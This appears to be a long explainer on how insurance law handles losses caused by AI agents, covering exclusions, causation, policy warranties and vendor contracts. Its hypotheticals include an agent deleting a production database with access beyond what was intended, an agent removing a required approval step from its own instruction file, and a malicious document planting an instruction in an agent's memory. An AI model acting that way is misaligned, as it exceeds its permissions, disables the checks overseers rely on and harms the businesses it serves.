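This helped policyholders whose losses had a covered cause, but it could help insurers when another cause is excluded. The law firm Fenchurch Law explains that under English law, when a loss has two causes of similar importance and one is covered, the insurer pays if the policy does not mention the other cause, but not if the policy excludes it. The firm warns that the COVID-19 ruling makes it easier to find several proximate causes, and so easier for an insurer to identify an excluded one.

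Suppose thousands of companies' agents retry failed requests at the same moment and overwhelm a supplier's system. The system would still have failed if any one agent had not retried. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, an insurer could still argue that its customer's agent was one of the causes, and rely on an AI exclusion.

A later case shows how harsh the rule for excluded causes can be. In 2021, building work near the University of Exeter's campus uncovered a bomb dropped in 1942. Experts detonated it, and the explosion damaged the university's buildings. The policy excluded loss "occasioned by war". DLA Piper's *Case Comment* (2023) reports that the Court of Appeal found two causes of roughly equal importance and ruled for the insurer, Allianz. Simmons & Simmons' *War exclusions and proximate cause* identifies the two causes as the dropping of the bomb and its detonation, neither of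 which would have caused the damage alone.

The detonation was a deliberate human decision made 79 years later, but the university's claim still failed. An English insurer would cite the case against a company that argues a person's later approval, rather than the agent's mistake, caused its loss. The rule is close to the opposite of the one in Partridge, where one covered cause was enough for the policy to pay even though another cause was excluded.

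### Unclear wording and cover that disappears

If the causation argument favours the insurer, the policyholder can still argue that the exclusion is ambiguous and that the court should read it against the insurer. A broad phrase can be ambiguous in context even when its dictionary meaning includes the loss.

In February 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts considered whether an insurer had to defend an estate agency accused of using an architect's drawings in a house advertisement without permission. The agency's policy excluded disputes involving the "improper use" of funds, account information or other property. Nossaman's *Judge applies well established rules of policy interpretation* (2026) reports that the judge stressed context and required the insurer to defend the agency. The exclusion did not concern AI, but a policyholder could cite the case against an insurer that reads a few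 words of an AI exclusion in isolation.

Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026) predicts that insurers will invoke AI exclusions even when AI played only an incidental part in a claim. The law firm, which writes for policyholders, suggests negotiating an exception for incidental use. Such an exception would protect a policyholder more reliably than rules of interpretation, because a court that finds an exclusion's wording clear will apply it, as happened to General Refractories. Some courts also apply those rules less generously to a large company that negotiated the wording itself.

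A policyholder might instead concede that the exclusion is clear but argue that it takes away nearly everything the policy promised. Dubose and Van Houten say that an exclusion must not "swallow" the cover. They argue that as businesses adopt AI for marketing, customer service and hiring, almost any claim could have some connection to it. They think the argument is strongest for technology companies.

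The argument that an exclusion leaves too little cover, making the policy illusory, would be weak for a shop with a generative AI exclusion on its general liability policy, since the policy still pays when a customer slips on a wet floor. The argument is much stronger for a software company whose developers write nearly all their code with AI. An absolute exclusion on its technology policy could remove cover for almost every bug, the main risk the company bought the policy to cover. The insurer would reply that the policy still covers other claims, such as those over code that people wrote. Courts differ on how little cover must remain before they call a policy illusory, and many will uphold an exclusion if the policy still covers some realistic claims.

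Dubose and Van Houten also suggest looking at older policies. A general liability policy usually covers injury that happened while it was in force, even if the lawsuit comes years later. If an insurer added an AI exclusion in 2026, the policyholder can cite that change as evidence that its 2023 policy covered AI losses. The insurer can reply that the exclusion only clarified its position. Older policies could help a company whose chatbot harmed users over several years, but not one whose agent deleted a database last week.

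### What courts did with the pollution exclusion

The closest decided cases concern pollution exclusions. In 1970, US insurers began excluding pollution from general liability policies unless the release was "sudden and accidental". After years of litigation over those words, they dropped the exception in 1985, creating what became known as the absolute pollution exclusion. It defined pollutants as any "irritant or contaminant", including chemicals and fumes. Read literally, that definition could include almost any harmful substance.

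The Supreme Court of California's *MacKinnon v. Truck Ins. Exch* (2003) is a leading case for reading the pollution exclusion narrowly. A landlord hired a pest control company to kill wasps around an apartment building. A tenant died, and her parents alleged that pesticide had killed her. The insurer at first paid for the landlord's defence, then withdrew, citing the pollution exclusion. The landlord settled for $10,000 and sued the insurer.

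The lower courts sided with the insurer, but the Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that almost anything can irritate or contaminate under some circumstances. The insurer's reading would extend the exclusion to a swimmer's allergic reaction to chlorine or to iodine dropped on a cut, which an ordinary policyholder would not call pollution. The court therefore limited the exclusion to what people commonly think of as pollution, which did not include spraying for wasps.

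Florida's Supreme Court had taken the literal approach five years earlier in *Deni Associates v. State Farm*. That litigation also involved insecticide, which someone had accidentally sprayed on bystanders, and the court held that the exclusion applied. Because it found the wording clear, it declined to consider why insurers had written the exclusion. It promised not to interpret policies in ways that produced absurd results, but the California court thought that promise was "a recipe for judicial confusion" when the literal reading itself led to absurdity.

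By 2003, the narrow reading had more support. The California court listed ten decisions by other states' highest courts that had read the exclusion narrowly and five that had read it literally, with Pennsylvania on both lists. The exclusion still applies to some losses under the narrow reading. A California appeal court later applied it when a furniture-stripping business released a toxic solvent into a public sewer and seriously injured a worker.

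A court following *MacKinnon* might limit an AI exclusion to what businesses commonly think of as AI losses. The exclusion would then clearly apply to a chatbot's defamatory answer or an agent's deletion of a database, but might not apply to an injury at a warehouse that used AI to plan staff rotas. A court following *Deni* would start with the definition and the linking words, and might exclude all three losses.

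The comparison is imperfect. Insurers wrote the pollution exclusion with industrial contamination in mind, and the court found no evidence that they meant it to apply to ordinary negligence. But Berkley's exclusion expressly applies to any use of AI by anyone, so a court would find it harder to say that the insurer had a narrower purpose.

Insurers' statements to regulators could also matter. The California court noted the lack of evidence that insurers had warned regulators or buyers of such a large reduction in cover, or had lowered premiums to reflect it. The thousands of filing records for AI exclusions may contain explanations of the exclusions' purpose. If an insurer told a regulator that its exclusion was narrow and later argued for a broad reading, a policyholder would want the record of that statement.

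### Lawsuits that mix AI with other complaints

An insurer may still have a duty to defend a lawsuit despite an AI exclusion if the suit also includes claims outside that exclusion. Dubose and Van Houten explain that if any claim in a suit is potentially covered, the insurer must generally defend the whole suit.

Suppose a rental business sues the deployer over the deleted database and also alleges that the deployer's billing software overcharged it for a year. The AI exclusion might remove coverage for the first claim but wouldn't affect the second. If the technology policy potentially covers the billing claim, the insurer would normally have to pay to defend both claims. In some states, it could later ask the deployer to repay defense costs that related only to the excluded claim.

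However, the second claim must not depend on the AI. An allegation that the deployer failed to supervise its agent only redescribes the same loss. The missing backup falls between these two examples, because the insurer would call it part of the deletion and the policyholder would call it a separate failure.

The people suing may not know or care that AI was involved. A rental business might allege only that the deployer lost its booking data. When an insurer decides whether to defend a suit, some states largely limit it to the complaint and the policy, while others let it use outside evidence. In the stricter states, the insurer might have to defend a suit that never mentions AI, even if the deployer knows an agent deleted the data. The insurer could still dispute whether it must pay any damages once the facts are known.

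### Logs, prompts and the burden of proof

An insurer that relies on an AI exclusion usually has to prove both that AI was involved and that the loss arose out of it. The deployer's staff may remember little about an event that took nine seconds, so the records are important evidence, and several companies may each hold part of them.

| Record | What it can help to prove | Who is likely to hold it |
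|---|---|---|
| Prompts and standing instructions | What people told the agent to do or avoid | The deployer or the company that sells the agent |
| Commands sent to other software | What the agent did, and in what order | The deployer, the agent's seller, and the bank or hosting company that received the commands |
| Model and version records | Which system was running, and whether it meets the exclusion's definition of AI | The agent's seller and the model's developer |
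| Permissions and credentials | Whether the agent had authority to act | The deployer and the hosting company |
| Approval records | What a person saw, and how long they spent on it | The deployer or its software supplier |

A prompt shows only what someone asked the agent to do. If a person and an agent used the same credentials, it may be especially hard to tell from the command log which of them sent a command. The claims handler may need to match timestamps across several companies' records. Vendors may keep those records only for a limited period, so a deployer that discovers a loss should immediately ask them to preserve everything.

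Missing records usually count against the party with the burden of proof. Suppose the deployer can show that its database vanished and that its policy covers system failures, but nobody can tell whether an agent or an employee deleted it. The insurer has not proved that its exclusion applies and should lose. The same gap would count against the deployer if it had to prove unauthorised access, or that the loss fell within the exclusion's exception for work that a person reviewed.

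The rule can work differently when two causes produce damage that nobody can separate. Farella Braun + Martel's *New California Supreme Court Decision Reaffirms Concurrent Proximate Cause Rule* describes an environmental case in which insurers said the State of California could not prove which part of the damage came from covered overflows. The court applied Partridge and refused to end the case on that ground. If a disk fault and an AI agent both corrupted a company's records, the company might make a similar argument for coverage of customers' claims against it.

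Keeping no logs can leave a deployer worse off. Policies usually require the policyholder to cooperate with the insurer's investigation, and a company that deletes evidence after a loss risks losing its cover. In US federal courts, if a party destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, a judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to that party. Good records may also be the deployer's only way to show that a person, not the agent, made the mistake.

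The deployer should also be careful about discussing the claim with a chatbot, because an insurer might ask for those conversations along with the agent's logs. Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights May 2026* (2026) highlights two federal rulings from February 2026, *United States v. Heppner* and *Warner v. Gilbarco*, on whether a person's use of AI stays confidential in litigation.

### A payment that an employee approved without checking

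A hypothetical accounting firm pays suppliers for its clients. Its AI agent reads invoices and prepares the payments, and an employee must approve them before the bank sends any money. The agent prepares a $400,000 payment to the wrong company. The employee approves it in a batch of 60 payments in under two minutes, without opening any invoices. The company that receives the money is insolvent, and the client sues the accounting firm for negligence. The firm's professional liability policy would normally cover the claim but includes Berkley's absolute AI exclusion.

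The insurer's best argument is that the loss arose out of the use of AI, because the client would still have its $400,000 if the agent had prepared the payment correctly. The exclusion makes no exception for work that a person approved. The insurer can also argue that the employee's carelessness was not an independent cause, because approving a correct payment would have done no harm. In England, the insurer could add that the employee's approval was like the detonation at Exeter, a later human act that combined with an excluded cause.

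The policyholder's best case starts with the client's allegation that the firm failed to check payments, which is what clients pay an accounting firm to do. An employee who approves 60 payments unread would also have missed a junior clerk's mistake. The firm could compare that habit to the altered gun in Partridge, since approving payments unread was dangerous whether or not AI prepared them. It could also argue that if the agent prepares every payment, the insurer's reading removes most of the cover the firm bought for this part of its business.

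The most important fact is where the wrong account details came from. If the agent misread the invoice, the insurer has the stronger case in Pennsylvania, New York and England, but the result in California is less certain. If an employee typed the wrong details into the firm's supplier list and the agent copied them accurately, a clerk using the same list would have sent the money to the same place. The loss would have happened without AI, so the exclusion should not apply even under a "but for" test.

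What the employee saw also matters. If the agent warned that the invoice and the account didn't match, and the employee approved the payment anyway, the firm can more credibly argue that human judgment caused the loss. If the screen showed only a total and a button marked "approve all", the approval looks like a formality in an automated process. The approval log could show what the employee saw, but the firm may have to get it from the payment software vendor.

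If the client's lawsuit also alleges that the firm filed a tax return late, and no AI was involved in the filing, the insurer may still have to defend the whole case while the parties dispute who pays the $400,000. But if the client sues only over the payment and names the agent as its cause, the firm may have to pay its own lawyers from the start.

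## Checking whether a change to the AI system has ended the cover

A business rarely loses its insurance just because it changed its AI system during the policy year. The insurer has to identify a term that the change breached. The consequences then depend on the wording of that term, the law that governs the policy, and often whether the change could have contributed to the loss. Depending on these factors, the policyholder can lose a whole claim, and occasionally the whole policy.

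Checking for changes matters more for AI agents than for most insured property because agents seldom stay the same for a year. The deployer rewrites the agent's instructions and connects it to more software, and the developer may replace the model the agent runs on. Within a few months, the insurer may be covering a very different agent from the one its underwriter approved.

An insurer could dispute cover on several grounds, each of which requires different evidence. It could argue that the policy prohibited the change or that the policyholder should have reported it. It could also argue that the application described the system falsely, or that the policyholder let a required safeguard lapse or failed to install an update.

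### A ban on changes

The clearest published ban in an AI product comes from a warranty that Armilla AI offered in 2024, through the broker One80 Intermediaries, to companies that had bought an AI model from a vendor. Armilla tested the model first and would reimburse the buyer up to the model's annual cost if the model later fell short of the tested performance. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) lists a price of 3% to 5% of the model subscription, plus an assessment fee of $10,000 to $20,000.

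The warranty excluded any modification by the vendor that "changes the performance relative to the AI Verification Report", which was Armilla's record of its tests. The exclusion would therefore not apply to a modification that left performance unchanged, such as a redesigned menu.

The exclusion was still harsh on the buyer, who could lose protection because the vendor changed the model, perhaps without telling anyone. It could also exclude losses from a bad update, which is one of the likelier reasons for a model to get worse. Armilla's position is understandable, since it had priced cover for the model it tested and knew nothing about its replacement.

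A new version could also cause a claim to fail for lack of evidence. One80 Intermediaries' *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists what a buyer had to provide, including the data needed to reproduce the fault and access to the version of the model used in production. A buyer might have been unable to comply if the vendor had already retired that version.

This was a performance warranty with a low cap, so it would have covered very little of the hypothetical $2 million loss from the deletion. Armilla now sells liability insurance on different terms.

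### Altered software and missed updates in self-driving cars

The UK has already legislated on how software changes affect insurance for self-driving cars. Under section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer of such a car is liable for accidents the car causes while driving itself. Section 4, as Parliament passed it in 2018, lets the insurer limit that liability when someone has tampered with the software or neglected it. It works as follows:

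1. The insurer identifies who suffered the damage, because the Act treats insured people and outside victims differently.
2. If an insured person suffered it, the policy may exclude or limit payment for an accident that was the "direct result" of one of two things. One is a software alteration that the policy prohibits and that the insured person made or knew about. The other is a failure to install a safety-critical update, if the insured person knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that it was safety-critical.
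3. If that insured person is not the policyholder, a prohibited alteration counts against them only if they knew at the time of the accident that the policy prohibited it.
4. If an outside victim suffered the damage, the insurer has to pay. It can then recover the money from an insured person who was responsible for the alteration or missed update, to the extent that the policy allows.

An update is safety-critical if using the vehicle without it would be unsafe.

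Suppose a car's owner installs prohibited software that makes the car brake later. The car hits a cyclist, and the owner breaks a wrist. The insurer can refuse the owner's claim if the policy allows it, but it must pay the cyclist and then try to recover the money from the owner. If the owner has no money, the insurer bears the cost. If a failed sensor caused the crash and the new software played no part, the insurer has to pay both.

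No similar statute protects the victims of a business's AI agent. If the deployer's insurer validly refuses to pay for the $2 million deletion because of a prohibited change, the rental businesses can claim only against the deployer, which may not have $1 million.

Missed updates may also be less common for AI agents than for cars. The developer of a hosted model installs updates itself, so the deployer often has nothing to install. Missed updates are more likely when a deployer runs its own copy of a model, keeps using an old version after the developer has warned about it, or neglects the ordinary software around the agent.

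### A duty to report changes

Some policies require the policyholder to tell the insurer about material changes. Without such a term, a policyholder in England or the United States generally has no duty to report changes during the policy period. English courts read these terms narrowly. In *Kausar v Eagle Star*, the Court of Appeal treated a clause about increased risk as applying only when circumstances had changed so much that the parties could not be said to have agreed to cover the new situation.

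The traditional US rule on increased hazard comes from fire insurance. For decades, the standard fire policy suspended cover while the hazard was increased "by any means within the control or knowledge of the insured". A warehouse owner who began storing fireworks could lose cover, but would normally regain it by removing them. Courts usually required the increase in danger to be substantial and lasting. Cyber and technology policies do not normally contain this clause, and an insurer could not assume that a court would apply it to an AI agent.

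A duty to report material changes is only as clear as its definition of "material". In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies AI agents against its own standard, proposed a definition in its *Response to Consultation*. The document was advice to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, and is not a policy term. The proposed definition covers any change that could reasonably alter the system's risk, weaken a relevant control, take the system outside its approved limits, or undermine an earlier assessment.

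AIUC's examples of changes include a new model version, fine-tuning, different safety settings, new system prompts, wider permissions, and changes to an agent's memory or ability to delegate. They also include changes outside the system, such as new kinds of customer or new threats. AIUC suggests that a bank should usually retest only the parts that a change affects.

That makes sense for a bank deciding what to retest. The same list would be almost unworkable as a duty to notify an insurer, because a company that adjusts its prompts every week could breach its policy each time. A deployer that is offered such a term could ask for a short list of reportable changes and a deadline for the insurer to object.

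### A false statement in the application

A statement that was true when the policyholder made it does not become false because the system later changes. If a deployer said in January that a person approves every deletion and dropped that step in June, the January answer was still true, and the insurer would need to rely on some other term. But most business policies last a year, so the deployer will soon have to answer the question again, and repeating the old answer at renewal would be a misrepresentation.

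The best-known recent cyber insurance case on false applications is *Travelers v. International Control Services*. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, told Travelers in March 2022 that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. The policy began on 4 April, and criminals attacked ICS with ransomware in May. According to Browne Jacobson, Travelers then discovered that ICS had allegedly used multi-factor authentication for its firewall but not for its server or other systems.

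Travelers sued in July to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as if it had never existed. It told the court that it would not have issued the policy had it known the truth, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). About seven weeks later, ICS agreed, and the two companies jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the start, with no cover for any past, present or future claim (Insurance Journal, 2022). Because they agreed, the court did not rule on whether Travelers was right.

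The firewall allegation is a useful warning for companies that use agents. A company might tell its insurer that its agents cannot delete production data without a delay during which the deletion can be undone. PocketOS's founder could have said this honestly and still been wrong, because he had not realised what the agent's token could do.

In the United States, an insurer may be able to rescind a policy over an honest mistake, though the rules vary by state. In California, an insurer can rescind over a material false statement even if the policyholder did not intend to deceive anyone. Illinois law lets an insurer rescind over a misrepresentation that either was intended to deceive or materially affected its decision to accept the risk. An insurer that rescinds returns the premium and pays no claims, even those unrelated to the false answer.

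English law is more graduated. The UK's *Insurance Act 2015* requires a business to make a "fair presentation" of its risk before it buys or changes a policy. The business must disclose what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know, and what a reasonable search would have revealed. That search could well include checking what an AI agent's credentials allow it to do.

If the business gets this wrong, the insurer has a remedy only if it can show that it would have refused the policy or offered different terms. For a deliberate or reckless breach, it can refuse all claims and keep the premium. Otherwise the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done:

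- If it would have refused to insure the business at all, it can cancel the policy from the start but has to return the premium.
- If it would have insisted on other terms, it can apply those terms as though the policy had always contained them.
- If it would have charged more, it can reduce the claim in proportion. The share it pays is the premium it charged divided by the premium it would have charged.

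Suppose the deployer in the $2 million case had an English policy and paid a $12,000 premium. If the insurer proves it would have charged $20,000 had it known about the agent's access, it pays 60% of the claim, or $600,000 of the customers' $1 million before any deductible. If the insurer instead proves it would have added an absolute AI exclusion, the deployer would probably receive nothing.

AI questions on application forms will produce more of these disputes. Hopkins suggested that insurers ask who checks an AI system's output and what their qualifications are, how the company trains its users, and whether the system is open or ring-fenced. A company's answers to all of these could easily be accurate one year and inaccurate the next.

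### A safeguard that lapsed

A modification puts cover at most risk when the policy requires the company to maintain a particular safeguard, because that requirement turns a description of the system into a continuing promise.

*Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health* shows how broad that promise can be. Cottage, a California hospital network, left the records of about 32,500 patients accessible on the internet for roughly two months in 2013. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, funded a $4.125 million settlement and paid just over $1 million in legal and response costs. It reserved the right to reclaim the money, then sued to do so.

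The policy excluded losses connected with any failure to "continuously implement the procedures and risk controls identified in the Insured's application". Cottage had said in its application that it checked for security patches every week and installed them within 30 days, replaced factory default settings, and tracked changes to its network. Columbia Casualty Company's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) alleges that some of Cottage's software was so old that patches no longer existed, and that a server still had its factory default settings, which let anyone in anonymously.

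These are the insurer's allegations, and another account gives a different cause. *Columbia Casualty asks court to let it off the hook* (2015) reports that the breach happened after a vendor's employee removed security controls from a server. This could have mattered because the exclusion made exceptions for an insured person who bypassed a control negligently, or deliberately but without the company's permission. Cottage would have had to show that the vendor's employee counted as an insured person, which seems doubtful. An endorsement for healthcare companies added another exception, for replacing a control with one at least as effective. A deployer that often updates its agent should ask for that wording.

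The courts do not appear to have ruled on the exclusion. A federal judge dismissed the first suit in July 2015 because the policy required the parties to try mediation or arbitration first, and he did not address the central issue (Business Insurance (2015)). Columbia sued again after mediation failed. By 2017 the second suit was on hold because of a parallel case in state court, and Columbia asked a federal appeals court to restart it (Sistrunk (2017), in *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*). Cottage argued that the order pausing the suit could not be appealed (Sistrunk (2017), in *Cyberattack Coverage Case Rightly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*).

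In February 2024, ransomware disabled about 80% of the city network in Hamilton, Ontario. The city's insurance policy excluded losses if the absence of multi-factor authentication was the root cause of the breach, and the city had not finished installing it. According to Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025), the insurer rejected the claim, and the city took no legal action after a third party reviewed the decision. The local broadcaster CHCH puts the rejected claim at $5 million, so taxpayers would have borne most of the $18.3 million even if the insurer had paid.

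Hamilton's term applied only if the missing safeguard was the root cause of the loss. Columbia's required a much weaker link, since it covered losses "in any way involving" the failure. A deployer negotiating a term about AI safeguards would do far better with Hamilton's wording.

### When the lapse had nothing to do with the loss

English law limits when an insurer can refuse a claim because a safeguard lapsed, whatever the policy's wording on causation. A warranty is a strict promise by the policyholder, for example that a person will approve every large payment. Breaking one used to end the insurer's liability permanently, but section 10 of the Insurance Act 2015 abolished that rule. A breach now suspends cover until the policyholder remedies it.

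The suspension also applies to a loss that occurs after the breach has ended if its cause arose during the breach. Suppose a deployer has warranted that a filter will screen incoming documents for hidden instructions. It turns the filter off on Monday and restores it on Wednesday. On Tuesday a malicious document plants an instruction in the agent's memory, and on Friday the agent follows it and deletes a database. The insurer can refuse to pay, even though the filter was working on Friday, because the loss is attributable to what happened on Tuesday.

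Section 11 applies to terms meant to reduce the risk of a particular kind of loss, or of loss at a particular place or time. The insurer cannot rely on a breach of such a term if the policyholder shows that the breach "could not have increased the risk of the loss which actually occurred". For example, if a company breaches its policy by no longer requiring approval for large payments, and its agent then deletes a database, the insurer should still pay for the deletion.

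A policyholder can fail this test even if the breach did not cause the loss. Suppose the agent instead sends a large payment to the wrong account, and the company proves that the employee who used to approve payments never read them. The missing approval may not have caused the loss, but in principle it could have increased the risk, so section 11 probably would not help the company. The explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* confirm that the insurer keeps its defence if the breach could have had some bearing on the risk.

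Section 11 has two other limits. First, it does not apply to a term "defining the risk as a whole", such as one limiting a car policy to private use. If an AI policy covers only a named version of a model, the insurer could argue that the version defines the whole risk, so section 11 does not apply. The policyholder would answer that the version number is just another precaution. English courts do not appear to have decided this for software. Second, insurers can exclude sections 10 and 11 from business policies if the replacement term is clear and they draw it to the customer's attention before the sale.

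The label on a term also matters, though calling every term a "condition precedent" does not make it one. Pinsent Masons' *Insurance Act 2015 changes to conditions precedent* explains that breaching a condition precedent lets an insurer decline the claim, while breaching a mere condition entitles the insurer only to damages, which are usually small.

US law has no national equivalent of section 11. New York's insurance statute comes fairly close, since a breach of warranty defeats a claim only if it materially increased the risk of a loss the policy covers. A Texas statute on fire insurance for personal property is more generous to policyholders because it requires the breach to have contributed to the loss. Other states give policyholders less help, and insurers may be able to avoid such rules by drafting the requirement as an exclusion. Columbia's policy contained both an exclusion and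 a condition precedent about the same controls.

Chubb advises risk managers to ask underwriters which controls against payment fraud they expect and whether those controls will be warranties. Buyers could usefully ask the same questions about an agent's permissions and approval steps before they sign.

### What AI insurers have published

Specialist AI insurers say much more about what they cover than about how changes affect that cover. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes aiSure, a range of products that pay for losses when an AI model underperforms. Underwriters examine how the customer updates and monitors the model, and the premium depends partly on how stable the model's performance is. Munich Re says it can insure models that a customer has fine-tuned, but it does not publish the policy wording, so it is unclear how further fine-tuning after the customer buys the policy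 would affect the cover.

Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* advertises cover for mistakes by AI agents, up to $25 million in total and $5 million per model. In one example, the policy lists a procurement agent with a target for order accuracy. The agent falls below the target and sends orders to the wrong suppliers, and the policy pays the clients' claims. The example suggests that Armilla covers specific systems for failing to meet agreed measures of performance. Armilla's public description does not make clear whether, if a customer replaces the model, the new one would count as the listed agent.

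If a policy depends on an AIUC certificate, the certificate's expiry could affect the cover. A certificate under AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, lasts 12 months and remains valid only if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The assurance company LRQA reports that certification enabled ElevenLabs to obtain insurance for its AI voice agents. It is unclear from the public accounts whether a missed test would end that insurance, or whether a new model released between tests needs approval. The AI insurer Testudo does not appear to have published its wording on changes either.

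Several insurers promise to cover "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate, often because the world no longer resembles its training data. CFC (2026) announced that new wording across its main products would address drift. A press release carried by FF News lists drift among the causes of loss that Armilla's policy covers.

Drift cover is valuable, but it doesn't settle whether a modified model is still covered. A loan model drifts when rising interest rates make its assumptions wrong, even though nobody has changed it. If the model gets worse because an engineer retrained it, it has been modified, and an insurer could treat that differently from drift. Chubb also expects disputes over whether the policyholder's monitoring for drift was reasonable.

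### Six changes to an agent

The table lists the likely effect of six common changes to the AI system on a technology policy that covers an agent's mistakes and has no AI exclusion. The actual effect would depend on the policy's wording and the governing law.

| Change | Term most likely to cause trouble | Likely effect on cover |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer writes a new system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | A duty to report material changes | Usually none, unless the new prompt removes a limit that the insurer relied on |
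| The deployer fine-tunes the model, training it further on its own data | A ban on changes, or a description limiting cover to a tested model | Serious if the policy insures a particular version, but otherwise small |
| The deployer gives the agent wider permissions | A promise to restrict access | Serious if the agent needed the new permission to cause the loss |
| The deployer disables a safety filter | A requirement to maintain safeguards | Serious if the filter could have prevented the loss, and less so in England or New York if it was irrelevant |
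| The vendor updates the model without telling the deployer | An exclusion for changes by the vendor | Usually none, unless the policy has such an exclusion |
| The agent alters its own instructions | A requirement to maintain or control safeguards | Uncertain, because most terms assume that a person made the change |

The change most relevant to the $2 million deletion is an expansion of the agent's permissions. Suppose the deployer's insurance application said, correctly, that its agent could read production data but not alter it. In March an engineer gives the agent full access to fix a bug and forgets to revoke that access. The agent deletes the database in June.

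The insurer could not easily rescind the policy, because the application was accurate. If the policy had an exclusion like Columbia's, the insurer would have a strong case for denying the claim, although the deployer could answer that the engineer was an insured person who had negligently bypassed a control. Under an English policy with a warranty of read-only access, cover would be suspended in June, and section 11 would not help the deployer because the extra access plainly increased the risk of deletion. If the engineer had removed the access in April and the agent had found another way to delete the database in June, the warranty would no longer prevent the deployer from recovering.

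It is harder for an insurer to hold a vendor's silent update against the deployer. The UK's 2018 Act penalises only alterations that an insured person made or knew about, and the old US fire clause likewise required the insured's control or knowledge. Armilla's 2024 warranty shows that an insurer can write the opposite rule. Knowledge may also be easier to prove than the deployer expects. If the vendor announced the update in an email that nobody read, the insurer will argue that the deployer knew or should have known. The deployer should ask its vendor for notice of new versions, and can often stay on a fixed version for a time.

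These terms are hardest to apply to an agent that alters its own instructions. Some agents can edit their own notes or instruction files. Suppose a company tells its agent to ask before deleting anything. After several delays, the agent removes that step from its instruction file without any employee knowing. Two weeks later, it deletes a customer's records.

Under wording like that of the 2018 Act, the company should keep its cover, because no insured person altered the software. Under Columbia's exclusion, the insurer could argue that the company failed to implement the approval step continuously. The exceptions for bypassing a control apply only to an "Insured Person", and an agent is not a person. The company might therefore lose its cover because the agent removed the approval step, when it might have kept it if an employee had secretly done the same. The insurer could also argue that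 the company chose to let the agent edit the file.

A buyer can close this gap by asking the insurer to treat an agent's unauthorised change the same way as an employee's. The buyer should also store dated copies of the instructions where the agent cannot edit them, since they may be the only proof of when the approval step was removed.

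## Following the loss into vendor contracts and product liability

If no policy pays for an agent's mistake, the deployer can try to recover its loss from the companies that supplied the agent. An insurer that has paid the claim can try the same through subrogation. The standard terms the deployer accepted when it opened its account will usually hinder both.

### What an insurer can recover

An insurer that sues by subrogation acquires only the rights its policyholder had. A liability cap or arbitration clause that binds the deployer therefore generally binds its insurer too. Many policies let a business waive claims against a vendor before a loss, but a waiver after the loss destroys the insurer's right to recover and may breach the policy.

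The deployer and its insurer may also compete for the same money from a vendor. Many US states let a policyholder recover its uninsured losses before the insurer takes anything, although the policy can often change that order. If the vendor owes very little, the insurer may get nothing.

If a developer's agent breaks into a company that never bought anything from the developer, the liability caps in the developer's sales terms don't bind that company or its insurer. They still need a legal ground for a claim against the developer, which can be hard to find for purely financial losses.

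### What the vendors promise to pay for

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft promise to defend business customers against certain claims and pay the resulting damages. These indemnities mostly cover intellectual property disputes, such as a photographer's claim that an AI-generated image copies her work. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit the indemnity to claims that the customer's paid use of the service, or its output, violates someone's intellectual property rights. None of the four companies' standard indemnities covers the cost of a deleted database.

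The terms on agents put responsibility on the customer. Google Cloud's service terms make the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions, for the access it gives the agent, and for supervising it in production. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make the customer responsible for what agents do on its behalf and for oversight that suits the task. Google Cloud added its agent terms in April 2025, and ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to online terms, dates OpenAI's clause to 30 September 2026.

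Google's terms also specify that an agent's actions are not "Generated Output", and its indemnity for infringing output covers only Generated Output. If a retailer's agent writes a product description that copies a competitor's text, the indemnity may apply. If the agent instead downloads and publishes the competitor's photographs, Google could refuse to pay because downloading and publishing are actions.

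Some contracts also require the customer to indemnify the vendor. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs when a third party brings a claim related to the customer's own application. In the hypothetical $2 million deletion, if the agent ran on OpenAI's model and the rental businesses sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the deployer to pay for its defence and any damages. The agreement's liability cap does not apply to that obligation, so the deployer could owe OpenAI far more than it could recover from OpenAI.

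Anthropic's version is narrower. It requires the customer to pay for claims related to data the customer supplied or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. Google's standard terms contain a similar requirement, and ConductAtlas reports that Google extended it in October 2026 to breaches involving AI agents.

### The liability caps

For most other claims, the four vendors' standard terms limit liability to roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Microsoft's limit for subscriptions counts only fees for the product involved. Because the caps are based on fees rather than potential losses, the deployer of a cheap agent with access to valuable data could bear most of a large loss.

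The terms also exclude certain kinds of damages. OpenAI's agreement excludes indirect damages, including lost profits, and Anthropic's excludes consequential and indirect damages, "including lost profits, business, contracts, revenue, goodwill, production, anticipated savings, or data". The deployer could argue that the cost of rebuilding a database is a direct loss and therefore not excluded. Anthropic would point to the word "data". Courts often read unclear wording against its drafter, but Anthropic's terms rule that out by treating neither side as the drafter.

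The vendors also differ in how much they promise about quality. OpenAI warrants that its services will materially match their documentation, so a deployer could bring a claim if a documented safeguard did not exist. Anthropic provides its services "as is". Its liability cap expressly applies to negligence and strict product liability (liability for a defective product without proof of carelessness).

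A liability cap does not limit every claim. OpenAI's cap does not apply to the company's own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A later version of the agreement took effect in January 2026 and, according to ConductAtlas's machine-generated summary, kept the 12-month cap. Anthropic's terms contain no exception for gross negligence, but California law governs them for most customers outside Europe. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury to someone's person or property. An ordinary software fault would not count as wilful injury.

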